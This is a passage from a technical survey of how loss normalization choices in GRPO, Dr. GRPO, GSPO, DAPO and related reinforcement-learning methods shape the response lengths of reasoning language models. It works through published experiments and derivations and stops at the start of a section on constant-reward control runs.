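$$\tilde R=\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma\,|o|},$$

with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ taken as fixed. In the example, a correct answer earns 0.0173 at 100 tokens and 0.0043 at 400, while a wrong one earns −0.0058 and −0.0014. The answer checker ignores length, but the policy learns as if its reward favoured short correct answers and long wrong ones. Measurements of length alone could never tell this apart from a real length term in the reward. An experimenter has to know the loss formula.

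### When the divisor raises the average length

Since the two preferences pull in opposite directions, the derivation does not by itself predict longer responses on average. The crude policy described earlier, which ends the response with the same probability at every position, shows what decides the outcome. With a constant divisor, responses get longer when the correct answers in a group have a higher mean length than the wrong ones. With each response's own length as the divisor, the comparison is between harmonic means. (The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. It lies below the ordinary mean, and further below it the more the lengths vary.)

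Suppose the correct answer in the example has 200 tokens and the wrong ones have 100, 200 and 400. The correct answer is then shorter than the ordinary mean of the wrong ones (233 tokens) but longer than their harmonic mean (171), so a constant divisor makes responses in this group shorter and GRPO's divisor makes them longer. If correct and wrong answers had the same distribution of lengths, neither loss would change the average length. GRPO's divisor adds length mainly where wrong answers vary more in length than correct ones, which seems likely in reasoning tasks, where some failed attempts stop early and others run long. A real model is also less constrained than this policy, since it can become quicker to stop when the text is going well and slower when it is not.

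Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, find a related result in the opening tokens that all responses in a group share. These tokens carry no information about which response was correct, and with equal weights their gradients cancel because the advantages sum to zero. Weights of $1/|o|$ leave a net weight of $\sum_i A_i/|o_i|$, which is −0.0014 in the example, so training makes the shared opening slightly less likely. If the correct answer had only 100 tokens, the sum would be +0.0072 and the opening would become more likely. Fontana and colleagues stress the case of short correct answers and expect the divisor to encourage shorter outputs, while Liu and colleagues stress wrong answers and expect longer ones. The formula allows both, depending on the lengths in the group.

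Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator, when the sum in the numerator also grows with response length. Their objection is correct for the value of the loss. Before the policy has changed, each of the $|o|$ token terms equals $A$, so their average is $A$ at any length, as the column for whole responses with GRPO's divisor shows.

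However, the objection fails for the gradient of the loss, which is what training follows. Under the crude policy with a mean length of 200 tokens, a wrong answer of $n$ tokens changes the logit for stopping in proportion to $A(1-n/200)$ before any division. This is $0.5A$ at 100 tokens and $-A$ at 400. Because $A$ is negative, the short wrong answer makes stopping less likely, and the long one makes it more likely and changes the logit twice as much. Dividing by length turns these values into $0.005A$ and $-0.0025A$, so the long answer now changes the logit half as much as the short one. The numerator does grow with length, but part of that growth discourages long wrong answers, and the divisor removes most of this effect. Fatemi and colleagues themselves conclude that GRPO lengthens wrong answers, using an argument about the end-of-response token that does not need the divisor.

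### GRPO against Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues tested the change by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. The questions came from the training set of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. Both runs used DeepSeek's R1 prompt template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tagged blocks. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty. They evaluated both models on five mathematics benchmarks during training.

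The length curves show responses growing under both losses while the training reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing in a way that Dr. GRPO's did not. On the benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter than GRPO's, at similar accuracy, so the extra tokens in GRPO's wrong answers had not improved accuracy.

Dr. GRPO contains no length divisor, and its responses still grew early in training as the model improved, so the divisor was not necessary for that growth. Longer attempts may have succeeded more often, or negative updates may have made the model slower to stop for reasons unrelated to the divisor. The comparison with GRPO links only the later growth and the extra length of wrong answers to the loss formula.

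Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a Llama-3.2-3B base model. Llama models gain little from this kind of training unless they are first trained on more mathematical text. With Dr. GRPO, average accuracy rose from 3.3% to 6.8% for the base model and from 6.0% to 14.8% for a version with further pretraining on mathematical web pages. Under GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which many researchers read as a sign of emerging long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length.

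The same paper contains data on R1-Zero that fit the bias less well. Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to R1-Zero and to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model DeepSeek trained it from. Correct responses averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, while wrong ones averaged 1,039 and 8,206. Both kinds became about eight times as long, although the divisor should favour shorter correct answers.

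Correct answers grew longer partly because R1-Zero solves harder questions, which take more work. But even the base model's wrong answers averaged only 1,039 characters, so adding the questions it used to miss could not have raised the average for correct answers to nearly 5,000. Either most of R1-Zero's growth came from something other than the length divisor, or the model learned from its wrong answers to keep writing and this tendency spread to correct ones, which is possible because the same weights produce both.

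The extra text in longer responses is not necessarily useful. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes re-examined its reasoning, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without this self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate.

### Other changes in Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, which could affect length too. The standard deviation is small when nearly all responses to a question are correct or nearly all are wrong. With 16 responses, it is 0.24 if one is correct and 0.5 if eight are, so dividing by it roughly doubles the first question's weight relative to the second's. Questions that the model almost always fails tend to have long responses. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* tested this term separately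 on Countdown, where dividing by the standard deviation made responses lengthen faster. Some of the gap between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may therefore come from this division, but Liu and colleagues did not test the two changes separately.

Published methods already cover every combination of the length divisor and the standard deviation divisor. According to Fontana and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, the original GRPO has both and Dr. GRPO has neither. The version that DeepSeek used for its later V3.2 model keeps the length divisor and drops the standard deviation, while GCPO does the opposite. Comparing the published response lengths of these methods would not isolate the effect of either divisor, because the methods also differ in other ways. For instance, DeepSeek's later version masks some tokens, and GCPO computes its probability ratio over whole responses.

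The four combinations are now easy to run in one codebase. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* lists the length divisor and the scaling by standard deviation as separate settings, and describes the original GRPO loss as length-biased and not recommended. In the training library verl, the method of averaging token losses is also an argument to the loss functions.

Replacing the divisor also changes the overall size of the gradient. In the table above, dividing by the constant 1,000 reduces every token's weight, by a factor of 10 in the shortest answer and 2.5 in the longest. If smaller gradients meant smaller updates, Dr. GRPO's responses might have grown less only because the model had changed less. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work but change the gradient norm.

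The size of the constant divisor should have little effect on training with AdamW, the optimizer developers usually use, because AdamW divides each step by a running estimate of recent gradient size. Fontana and colleagues prove that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves AdamW's updates unchanged, provided that the objective has no KL penalty and that a small stabilizing constant in AdamW's denominator is negligible. A constant divisor rescales the gradient in the same way, and Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. However, some reinforcement learning code sets the stabilizing constant to $10^{-5}$ instead of the usual $10^{-8}$, which could matter when gradients are small. The gradient also tends to grow as responses lengthen under a constant divisor, and AdamW's running estimate adjusts to this growth with a delay.

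Liu and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds, so their curves don't show how much GRPO's response lengths would vary between runs that differ only in seed. The Llama experiment partly makes up for this, because the same difference appeared in another model family. But chance could still have affected the size of the difference in either experiment, and readers can't put an error bar on the number of tokens Dr. GRPO saved.

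### Length divisors in PPO code

Other teams had reproduced R1-Zero's growing responses with PPO, whose published objective sums over tokens and has no length divisor. Because this seemed to be evidence against a bias specific to GRPO, Liu and colleagues examined the PPO loss in five open-source codebases (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and concluded that all five normalize it by response length. The practice predates GRPO, and they suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and averaging over tokens does no harm.

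If they are right, the PPO runs also used a length divisor, so those runs can't serve as a control for it. The five codebases are not all independent, though, since a comment in verl's code for computing advantages credits TRL's PPO trainer as the source.

Singhal and colleagues used TRL for the length-only runs. A copy of TRL's older PPO trainer on Hugging Face averages the policy loss over all response tokens in a mini-batch, the group of responses processed together in one update. A unit test for the averaging function, also on Hugging Face, confirms that it takes one mean over all unmasked entries. If a mini-batch held the four responses in the example, with 900 tokens in total, each token's loss would be divided by 900, so a wrong answer's length would not reduce its penalty per token.

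This departs less from the PPO formula than GRPO does. The divisor still changes from one mini-batch to the next, so a token counts for less when the other responses in its mini-batch are long. With one response per mini-batch, the two divisors are identical. A configuration file from the same copy on Hugging Face sets the default mini-batch to 128 responses, but users can change it, and defaults in 2023 may have been different. Singhal and colleagues report 32 responses on each of two GPUs and give no mini-batch size. They were so short of memory that they stored their models at 8-bit precision, so very small mini-batches are plausible.

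Uncertainty about the divisor matters little for the length-only reward. Below the target length, short responses get negative advantages and long ones get positive advantages, so either divisor pushes towards longer responses. The uncertainty matters more for standard PPO with a learned reward model, where a per-response divisor could have caused some of the 130-token increase on WebGPT. The 156-token cap during training would have limited this effect, because response lengths could vary far less than in reasoning runs, where responses can be thousands of tokens long.

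### Training only on correct or only on wrong answers

If the divisor lengthens responses through wrong answers, removing those answers from the updates should stop the growth. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *RL in Name Only?*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown. They compared GRPO with a simpler procedure that samples five responses per question and raises the probability of the tokens in correct responses. A second version also lowers the probability of the tokens in wrong responses, with equal weight. Every run lasted 300 steps and limited responses to 1,024 tokens.

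On test problems, the average length of wrong answers fell at first and then rose substantially under GRPO and under the version that trained on both kinds of answer. When the model trained only on correct answers, its wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones. Correct answers lengthened slightly in the first two runs and hardly at all in the third. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the way GRPO spreads one advantage evenly over all tokens and then scales it by length.

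The experiment supports only part of that explanation. It varied whether wrong answers entered the updates but did not change the length scaling. Negative updates can also lengthen responses without a divisor, by making the model less likely to stop where it stopped before. Samineni and colleagues' formula for their simpler procedure assigns fixed weights to correct and wrong responses and shows no length divisor, so it is unclear how much length scaling that run included.

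The average length of wrong answers could also rise because the model fails a different set of problems. For example, if a model gives 50 wrong answers of 100 tokens on easy problems and 50 of 300 tokens on hard ones, their mean length is 200 tokens. If it then learns to solve 40 of the easy problems, the mean rises to 267, although no wrong answer has become longer. The runs on Countdown ended at different accuracies: 71.4% for GRPO, 65.9% for training on both correct and wrong answers, and 53.6% for training only on correct ones. The model trained only on correct answers still failed many problems that the others solved, which would hold down the average length of its wrong answers. This is less of a problem for Liu and colleagues' comparison because GRPO and Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy.

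An experiment that varied the sign of the advantage and the divisor independently would separate the two explanations. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this experiment in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They computed advantages from the full group, then discarded either the correct or the wrong responses before the update. They later repeated both runs with Liu and colleagues' loss.

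They measured accuracy, not length, but one of their tests indicates length indirectly. They evaluated each model with a limit of 32,768 tokens and again with 8,192. The drop in accuracy under the lower limit shows how often a model needed more than 8,192 tokens to reach a correct answer.

| Training | Loss on AIME 2024 (points) | Loss on AMC 2023 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.58 | 10.39 |
| GRPO, all answers | 4.32 | 2.96 |
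| GRPO, wrong answers only | 5.26 | 4.76 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 3.75 | 2.41 |
| Liu and colleagues' loss, wrong answers only | 4.90 | 4.24 |
| Liu and colleagues' loss, correct answers only | 3.70 | 2.56 |

Under GRPO, the model trained only on wrong answers lost more accuracy than the one trained only on correct answers, by 1.51 points on AIME and 2.35 on AMC. Removing the length divisor and the standard deviation from the loss shrank these gaps to 1.20 and 1.68, so roughly 70% to 80% of the difference remained. If the loss of accuracy is a fair proxy for length, training on wrong answers favours longer responses mostly for reasons other than these two terms.

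The figures are too noisy to calculate a precise share. When Mu and colleagues evaluated a similar model four times, averaging 64 runs each time, its scores differed by up to 0.78 points on AIME and 0.47 on AMC. The change in the gap between the two losses could be noise on either benchmark, though the remaining gap on AMC is harder to attribute to noise.

All the trained models depended less on the higher limit than the original model did, including the one that GRPO trained only on wrong answers. The length bias should have made that model the most likely to produce ever longer text. But during training, the researchers cut responses off at 8,192 tokens and counted a response without an answer as wrong. Many of the wrong responses must have been ones cut off at the limit, and training against them makes such long responses rarer, even when the divisor weakens the penalty on each token.

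## When changing the loss normalization moves length the other way

Dr. GRPO curbed the growth of responses by dividing by a constant instead of by response length. Two teams have since removed division by response length from other algorithms and seen responses get longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues did so in February 2026 with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, and Tang and colleagues did so in July 2026, in tests for their trillion-parameter run. Dividing by response length pushes correct answers to be shorter and wrong ones to be longer, so its net effect depends on how much each kind of answer counts in the update.

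### Multiplying GSPO's loss by length

Training programs usually sample a large batch of responses and then make several weight updates from it. By the later updates, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for this token by token. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) computes a single ratio for the whole response $y$,

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

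which is the geometric mean of the token ratios, and can drop the entire response from the update when $s$ leaves a narrow range. For a response that stays in, the gradient is

$$s\,A\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

so GSPO keeps GRPO's length divisor. Liu, Yin and colleagues multiply each response's loss by $|y|$, which cancels it. They call the result LUSPO.

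They trained two text models on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems with integer answers. On validation problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens after GSPO and 3,940 after LUSPO, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 6,757 after GSPO and 11,014 after LUSPO. Removing the divisor made responses 51% longer for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher with LUSPO, at 14.7% against 11.8% for the smaller model and 83.6% against 76.7% for the larger.

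Responses from both text models also grew longer under GSPO, but more slowly. In a third model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which also reads images, responses shrank under GSPO when the researchers trained it on ViRL39K, a collection of questions about science, charts and diagrams. On the same data, GRPO made responses longer and LUSPO kept their length stable. GSPO's loss was not enough on its own to shorten responses, since they grew once the researchers added mathematics problems to the training data.

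The comparison between GSPO and LUSPO is cleaner than the one between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because only one factor in the loss changes. The reward included a penalty for responses near the token limit, but it was the same in both runs, and the text models' responses were on average far too short to incur it.

### Why the effect reverses

The first update on a fresh batch is identical under GRPO and GSPO, because every ratio is still 1. Liu, Yin and colleagues used batches of 128 prompts and a mini-batch size of 16. If both numbers count prompts, each batch gives eight updates, and the difference between GRPO and GSPO came from the last seven.

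Clipping acts differently on correct and wrong answers in those later updates. According to *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026), a response with a positive advantage loses its gradient when $s$ rises above the upper limit, and one with a negative advantage loses it when $s$ falls below the lower limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues set the limits at 0.998 and 1.0025, so a wrong answer stops contributing to the gradient once its tokens have become 0.2% less likely on average, while a correct one contributes until its tokens have become 0.25% more likely. Developers call this wider upper range "clip-higher". If drift is about equally large in both directions, clipping removes more wrong answers than correct ones.

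The divisor favours short correct answers over long ones, and this becomes its main effect once correct answers dominate the update. The effect of removing the divisor can then reverse, as the crude policy with a single stopping probability shows. Suppose the policy's mean length is 400 tokens and a group holds two correct answers of 200 and 640 tokens, each with advantage +1, and two wrong ones of 100 and 660 tokens, each with advantage −1. The table gives the push on the logit for stopping, in thousandths, with 400 as the constant divisor. A positive number makes responses shorter.

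| Answers in the update | Divided by own length | Divided by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and wrong | −4.95 (longer) | −0.50 (slightly longer) |
| Correct only | +1.56 (shorter) | −0.25 (slightly longer) |

Replacing the divisor with a constant weakens the push towards longer answers when all four answers are used, as Liu, Chen and colleagues found with Dr. GRPO. When only the correct answers are used, the same change turns a push towards shorter answers into a small push towards longer ones, as in LUSPO.

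Clipping would have to remove about three quarters of the wrong answers' weight before the divisor began to shorten responses in this example. Liu, Yin and colleagues do not report what share of correct answers and what share of wrong answers GSPO clipped. Their explanation fits the results, but they have not shown that clipping was strong enough to make the divisor shorten responses.

Clipping also depends on length. Because $s$ is an average over the response, a change in a few tokens moves it more in a short response than in a long one. If one token's log-probability rises by 0.5, the average rises by 0.005 in a 100-token response, which is enough to cross the upper limit, but by only 0.0005 in a 1,000-token response. Short correct answers may therefore be clipped more easily than long ones, which would counteract the collapse.

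Liu, Yin and colleagues also argue that high accuracy shortens responses and low accuracy lengthens them, because the divisor favours brevity only in correct answers. This does not follow from the advantages alone, because they sum to zero at any accuracy. With seven correct answers out of eight, for example, each correct answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. Accuracy could still matter if the model learned separately to shorten its correct answers and lengthen its wrong ones, because the average length would then follow whichever kind was more common.

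LUSPO does not remove every effect of length, because it keeps GSPO's ratio $s$. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses with the same average change in log-probability per token get the same ratio, even if their total probabilities changed by very different amounts. For example, if the average log-ratio is −0.002, a 100-token response has become 18% less likely and a 10,000-token response about 500 million times less likely, but GSPO and LUSPO give both an $s$ of 0.998.

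### Comparing the divisors

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth option for the divisor, after the response's own length, a constant and DAPO's token count. It averages the loss over all tokens of the correct answers in a group, does the same for the wrong answers, and weights the two averages by the number of responses in each set. In effect, this divides the loss on each token in a correct answer by the mean length of the correct answers, and likewise for wrong ones.

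The table shows the weight each rule gives to a response of $n$ tokens with advantage $A$, omitting factors common to the whole group. The last column applies to the crude policy when clipping removes no answers.

| Divisor | Each token | Whole response | Used by | Responses get longer when correct answers have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own length $n$ | $A/n$ | $A$ | GRPO, GSPO | the higher harmonic mean length |
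| Tokens in group or batch, $N$ | $A/N$ | $An/N$ | DAPO | the higher mean length |
| Constant $C$ | $A/C$ | $An/C$ | Dr. GRPO, and LUSPO in effect | the higher mean length |
| Mean length of correct or wrong answers, $\bar n_\pm$ | $A/\bar n_\pm$ | $An/\bar n_\pm$ | Balanced Aggregation | the higher mean length |

Dividing by the token count and dividing by a constant give the same direction for a single group, though not always the same size.

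### Length mass

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, derive the condition for equal token weights by counting tokens. A response that ends normally has $n_i-1$ ordinary tokens, which make stopping less likely when reinforced, and one end-of-response token, which makes it more likely. Han and colleagues add up the advantages of the ordinary tokens, subtract those of the end tokens, and call the result the length mass:

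$$\Phi=\sum_i\big[(n_i-1)A_i-A_i\big]=\sum_i A_i n_i-2\sum_i A_i=\sum_i A_i n_i.$$

The last step holds because GRPO's advantages sum to zero. When rewards are 0 or 1, a group of $G$ responses with a share $\mu$ correct gives

$$\Phi=G\,\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}}-L_{\text{inc}}),\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the mean lengths of correct and wrong answers. For one correct answer of 600 tokens and three wrong ones of 400, $\sigma$ is 0.433 and $\Phi$ is $4\times0.433\times200$, or about +346, so the update favours longer responses. If the wrong answers have 800 tokens each, $\Phi$ is −346 and the update favours shorter ones.

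Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO has "no length channel to exploit", since lengthening helps only if longer responses are more often correct. This seems to contradict the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues found, but the two groups analysed different losses. Although Han and colleagues call their loss GRPO, they use DAPO's divisor, which gives every token in the group the same weight. With GRPO's original divisor, the same count gives

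$$\Phi_{\text{own}}=\sum_i\frac{A_i(n_i-2)}{n_i}=-2\sum_i\frac{A_i}{n_i},$$

which depends on harmonic means, as under the crude policy. With one correct answer of 200 tokens and wrong ones of 100, 200 and 400, the length mass is −58 with equal token weights and +0.003 with the original divisor, so GRPO in its original form does have a length channel.

Even with equal weights, a positive length mass shows that longer responses to a prompt were more often correct, not that their length made them correct. If a model's wrong answers are short because it stopped too early, training will discourage stopping in general, and the model may learn to pad answers it already gets right.

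The derivation also assumes that every response ends with an end token. A response that hits the token limit has none, and it is usually both long and wrong, so it lowers the length mass.

Han and colleagues built their own method, Cliff, on a change in how advantages spread over a response. A second model finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, and the tokens before it no longer receive the full penalty. A setting $\lambda$ controls how much positive credit they get instead. The formula for length mass then predicts growth when

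$$\frac{L_{\text{cor}}}{L_{\text{inc}}}>1-\bar s\left(1+\lambda\,\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average share of a wrong answer that comes before the mistake. If that share is one half, correct answers need only be more than half as long as wrong ones at $\lambda=0$, whereas under DAPO's loss they must be longer.

Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 1,279 tokens after ordinary training, 1,506 with Cliff at $\lambda=0$, 1,481 at 0.5 and 1,959 at 1. All three Cliff runs gave longer responses, as the formula predicts, but raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 made no clear difference. The checker and the divisor stayed the same, so changing how the optimizer distributes credit was enough to make responses up to 53% longer. However, the second model adds information about where an answer went wrong, so one could also count Cliff as a change of reward.

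### Length gaps and variation in real runs

Huang and colleagues ran DAPO with three of the divisors, keeping the sampling, advantages and clipping limits the same. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They report accuracy averaged over six benchmarks and use response lengths to explain it. The table gives the highest accuracy during training and, after the slash, the accuracy at the last step.

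| Model and data | Own length | Token count | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% / 34.5% | 36.0% / 33.6% | 36.3% / 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% / 31.7% | 35.4% / 32.9% | 34.2% / 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% / 44.8% | 48.8% / 43.6% | 49.3% / 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% / 46.1% | 48.4% / 43.5% | 48.8% / 46.4% |

Huang and colleagues explain the results by two properties of the responses. If lengths vary widely, dividing each response's loss by its own length gives the tokens of long answers very little weight. If wrong answers are much longer than correct ones, weighting all tokens equally lets the wrong answers dominate the update. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had more variation in length and a smaller gap between wrong and correct answers, and they found that it did better when the loss was divided by the total token count. Qwen3-1.7B had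 less variation and a larger gap and, in their reading, did better when each response's loss was divided by its own length.

The accuracy figures support this only loosely. On DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended with higher accuracy when the loss was divided by each response's own length. On Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B reached higher peak accuracy when the loss was divided by the token count. The two models also had different token limits, 2,048 and 8,192. With only two models, the researchers could not vary one length property while holding the other fixed.

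Their loss curves are more useful for the question of length. Just after sampling, the loss with a token-count divisor equals

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i A_i n_i=-\frac{\Phi}{N},$$

which is the length mass with its sign reversed, per token. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this loss stayed well above zero during training, so the length mass was persistently negative and the update should have favoured shorter responses. Huang and colleagues interpret the loss under the other two divisors, which stayed near zero, as a sign of stability. But before the policy moves, those losses equal the average advantage, which is zero whatever the lengths. The flat curves follow from the formula and say little about how stable training was.

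Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared the divisors. In their main runs, they made one update per batch, so every probability ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. Early in training with the token-count divisor, the standard deviation of length among answers to the same prompt was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only 0.45 times the mean for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. When they divided each response's loss by its own length, training was stable on the second model but unstable on the first, whose wrong answers became much longer than its correct ones.

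This agrees with Liu, Chen and colleagues' account of wrong answers and with the arithmetic of harmonic means, by which the divisor has more effect when lengths vary widely. But removing the divisor does not keep responses short. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 with the token-count divisor and no length penalty.

In a preliminary experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues changed whether responses grew or shrank without changing the divisor. When they sampled responses to 512 prompts at a time and updated on 32 prompts at a time, making 16 updates per batch, responses shrank. Responses grew throughout training when each batch had 64 prompts and a single update. Clipping is only one possible cause, because the runs also differed in the number of prompts per update, and the run with shrinking responses had a growing mismatch between the probabilities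 computed by its sampling and training programs. Still, the result of comparing divisors under one batch configuration may not hold under another.

Training on only the shortest responses can also make responses longer. Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO, which samples 16 responses and trains on the eight shortest, and found that responses grew longer than with ordinary training. They suspect that leaving out the longest responses also left out long wrong answers that training would have penalized. *QLPO* (2026) reports the same failure and proposes that when the length mass divided by the number of tokens is negative, the update lowers the probability of the short responses in the selected group and so moves the policy towards the longer ones outside it. Han and colleagues would predict shorter responses from the same negative value, but their derivation follows only the end-of-response token,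 which may be a poor guide when training excludes half of the sampled responses.

### What an unbiased loss guarantees

Liu, Chen and colleagues say that dividing each response's loss by its own length introduces a bias, while Tang and colleagues say that this division "eliminates the mathematical bias toward longer responses". The two groups want different properties, and no weighting by length can have both.

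Suppose a loss gives every token in a response of $n$ tokens the weight $w(n)$. The loss is unbiased if, for every possible reward, the expected update is the gradient of the expected reward multiplied by the same positive constant $c$. It is length-invariant if a response's total weight, $n\,w(n)$, is the same at every length. We assume that the policy can produce responses of at least two lengths, that training can change their probabilities, and that each batch is used for only one update, so clipping has no effect.

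The expected update is then $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w(n)R]$, and an unbiased loss must satisfy

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w(n)-c)R\big]=0\quad\text{for every reward }R.$$

If the reward is 1 for a single response $y$ and 0 for all others, the condition becomes $(w(|y|)-c)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$, so $w$ must equal $c$ at the length of every response whose probability training can change. An unbiased loss therefore gives every token the same weight, so longer responses have more total weight. A length-invariant loss needs weights proportional to $1/n$, which are not constant. Weighting by length might still point in the right direction for a particular reward, but this is not guaranteed.

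The conflict disappears when all the compared responses have the same length, because $1/n$ is then constant. In *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build equal-length pairs for training instead of correcting the loss.

Weighting by length also changes the role of the baseline $b$, which leaves the expected update alone when every token has the same weight. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) shows that with a length weight $w$ the expected update for a prompt becomes

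$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[wR]-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w].$$

If $w=1/n$, the second term lowers the average of $1/n$, which favours longer responses, and a higher baseline $b$ makes this effect stronger. Two runs with the same reward and the same length divisor can therefore affect length differently because they estimate the baseline differently. An experimenter who compares PPO's value model with GRPO's group mean has to account for this.

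A control run with an unbiased loss shows how length changes when training follows the gradient of the reward. An unbiased update can lengthen responses if longer answers succeed more often, or shorten them if shorter answers do. *λ-GRPO* (2025) uses one parameter to cover GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and calls its zero setting "length-neutral", but a neutral weighting does not guarantee constant length either. Dr. GRPO comes close to an unbiased loss on the first update of each batch. LUSPO does not, because it still divides advantages by the group's standard deviation and so gives some prompts more weight than others. Later updates on the same batch involve clipping, and neither method then follows the exact gradient.

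### Ring-Zero and length inertia

Tang and colleagues gave every token the same weight in the loss during the first stage of training their trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, and responses lengthened steadily. They blame this token-level loss for what they call "length inertia", in which responses keep getting longer even on questions that no longer require it.

Tang and colleagues tested the loss on a smaller relative of the model, with 104 billion parameters. Responses grew markedly when they weighted all tokens equally and stayed about the same length when they divided each response's loss by its length. This is the opposite of the Dr. GRPO result and agrees with LUSPO. Clipping does not directly explain the growth, because their loss keeps every token's gradient. However, it multiplies each gradient by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, up to a limit of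 5, so a token that has become twice as likely counts double. As the policy changes, this tends to strengthen updates on correct answers and weaken those on wrong ones, which shifts the balance in the same direction as GSPO's clipping.

This test comes close to isolating the loss, but first-stage training also included a KL penalty summed over all tokens, and the researchers do not say whether they divided it by length along with the reward term. If they divided only the reward term, the penalty became thousands of times stronger relative to the reward on long responses, which could have kept length flat by itself.

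The direct evidence for length inertia is that responses kept getting longer during training even on simple questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt. Tang and colleagues explain that the model learned to produce more tokens as a safer way to collect reward. But each response is rewarded only once, however many tokens it has, and equal token weights also increase the total penalty on long wrong answers. If all 16 responses to a simple question are correct, their advantages are zero and the question contributes no reward gradient, so the growth on such questions must have come from training on harder ones. That would happen if correct answers to hard questions were longer than wrong ones, but Tang and colleagues do not report whether they were.

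They also compared limits of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Responses were nearly twice as long with the higher limit, but the reward was only slightly higher. Both runs used the same loss, so the comparison shows that the limit affects length but doesn't test whether the loss does. An answer that needs 20,000 tokens fails under the lower limit but can succeed under the higher one and reinforce long reasoning. In the trillion-parameter run, the researchers raised the limit from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, doubling it every 800 steps, so the longer responses in that run could have come from the limit or the loss.

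Another experiment changed the format reward and kept the loss the same. Under the looser rule, a response only had to mark off its reasoning, and length rose rapidly while the reward stagnated. The researchers read the responses and found that the model gave an answer and then kept producing garbled text. Under the stricter rule, a response earned credit only if it also put its answer in tags and ended immediately after the closing tag, and the runaway growth in length stopped.

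The looser reward gave no bonus or penalty for the garbled text, so something else must have made the model keep writing, perhaps the loss or tokens that training had reinforced for other reasons. The stricter rule shows that a reward can stop this growth, whatever started it. Together with the loss comparison, it also shows that changing either the reward or the loss can be enough to limit length in the same family of models.

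## Giving every response the same reward

The comparisons of length divisors all used a reward that scored correct answers above wrong ones. A constant-reward run removes that difference by giving every response the same score. If every response earns −0.5, no change in length can improve the expected reward, so any systematic change in length must come from the optimizer.

For a constant reward $r$, the gradient of the expected reward is

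$$r\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=r\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=r\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same identity in its analysis of GRPO.

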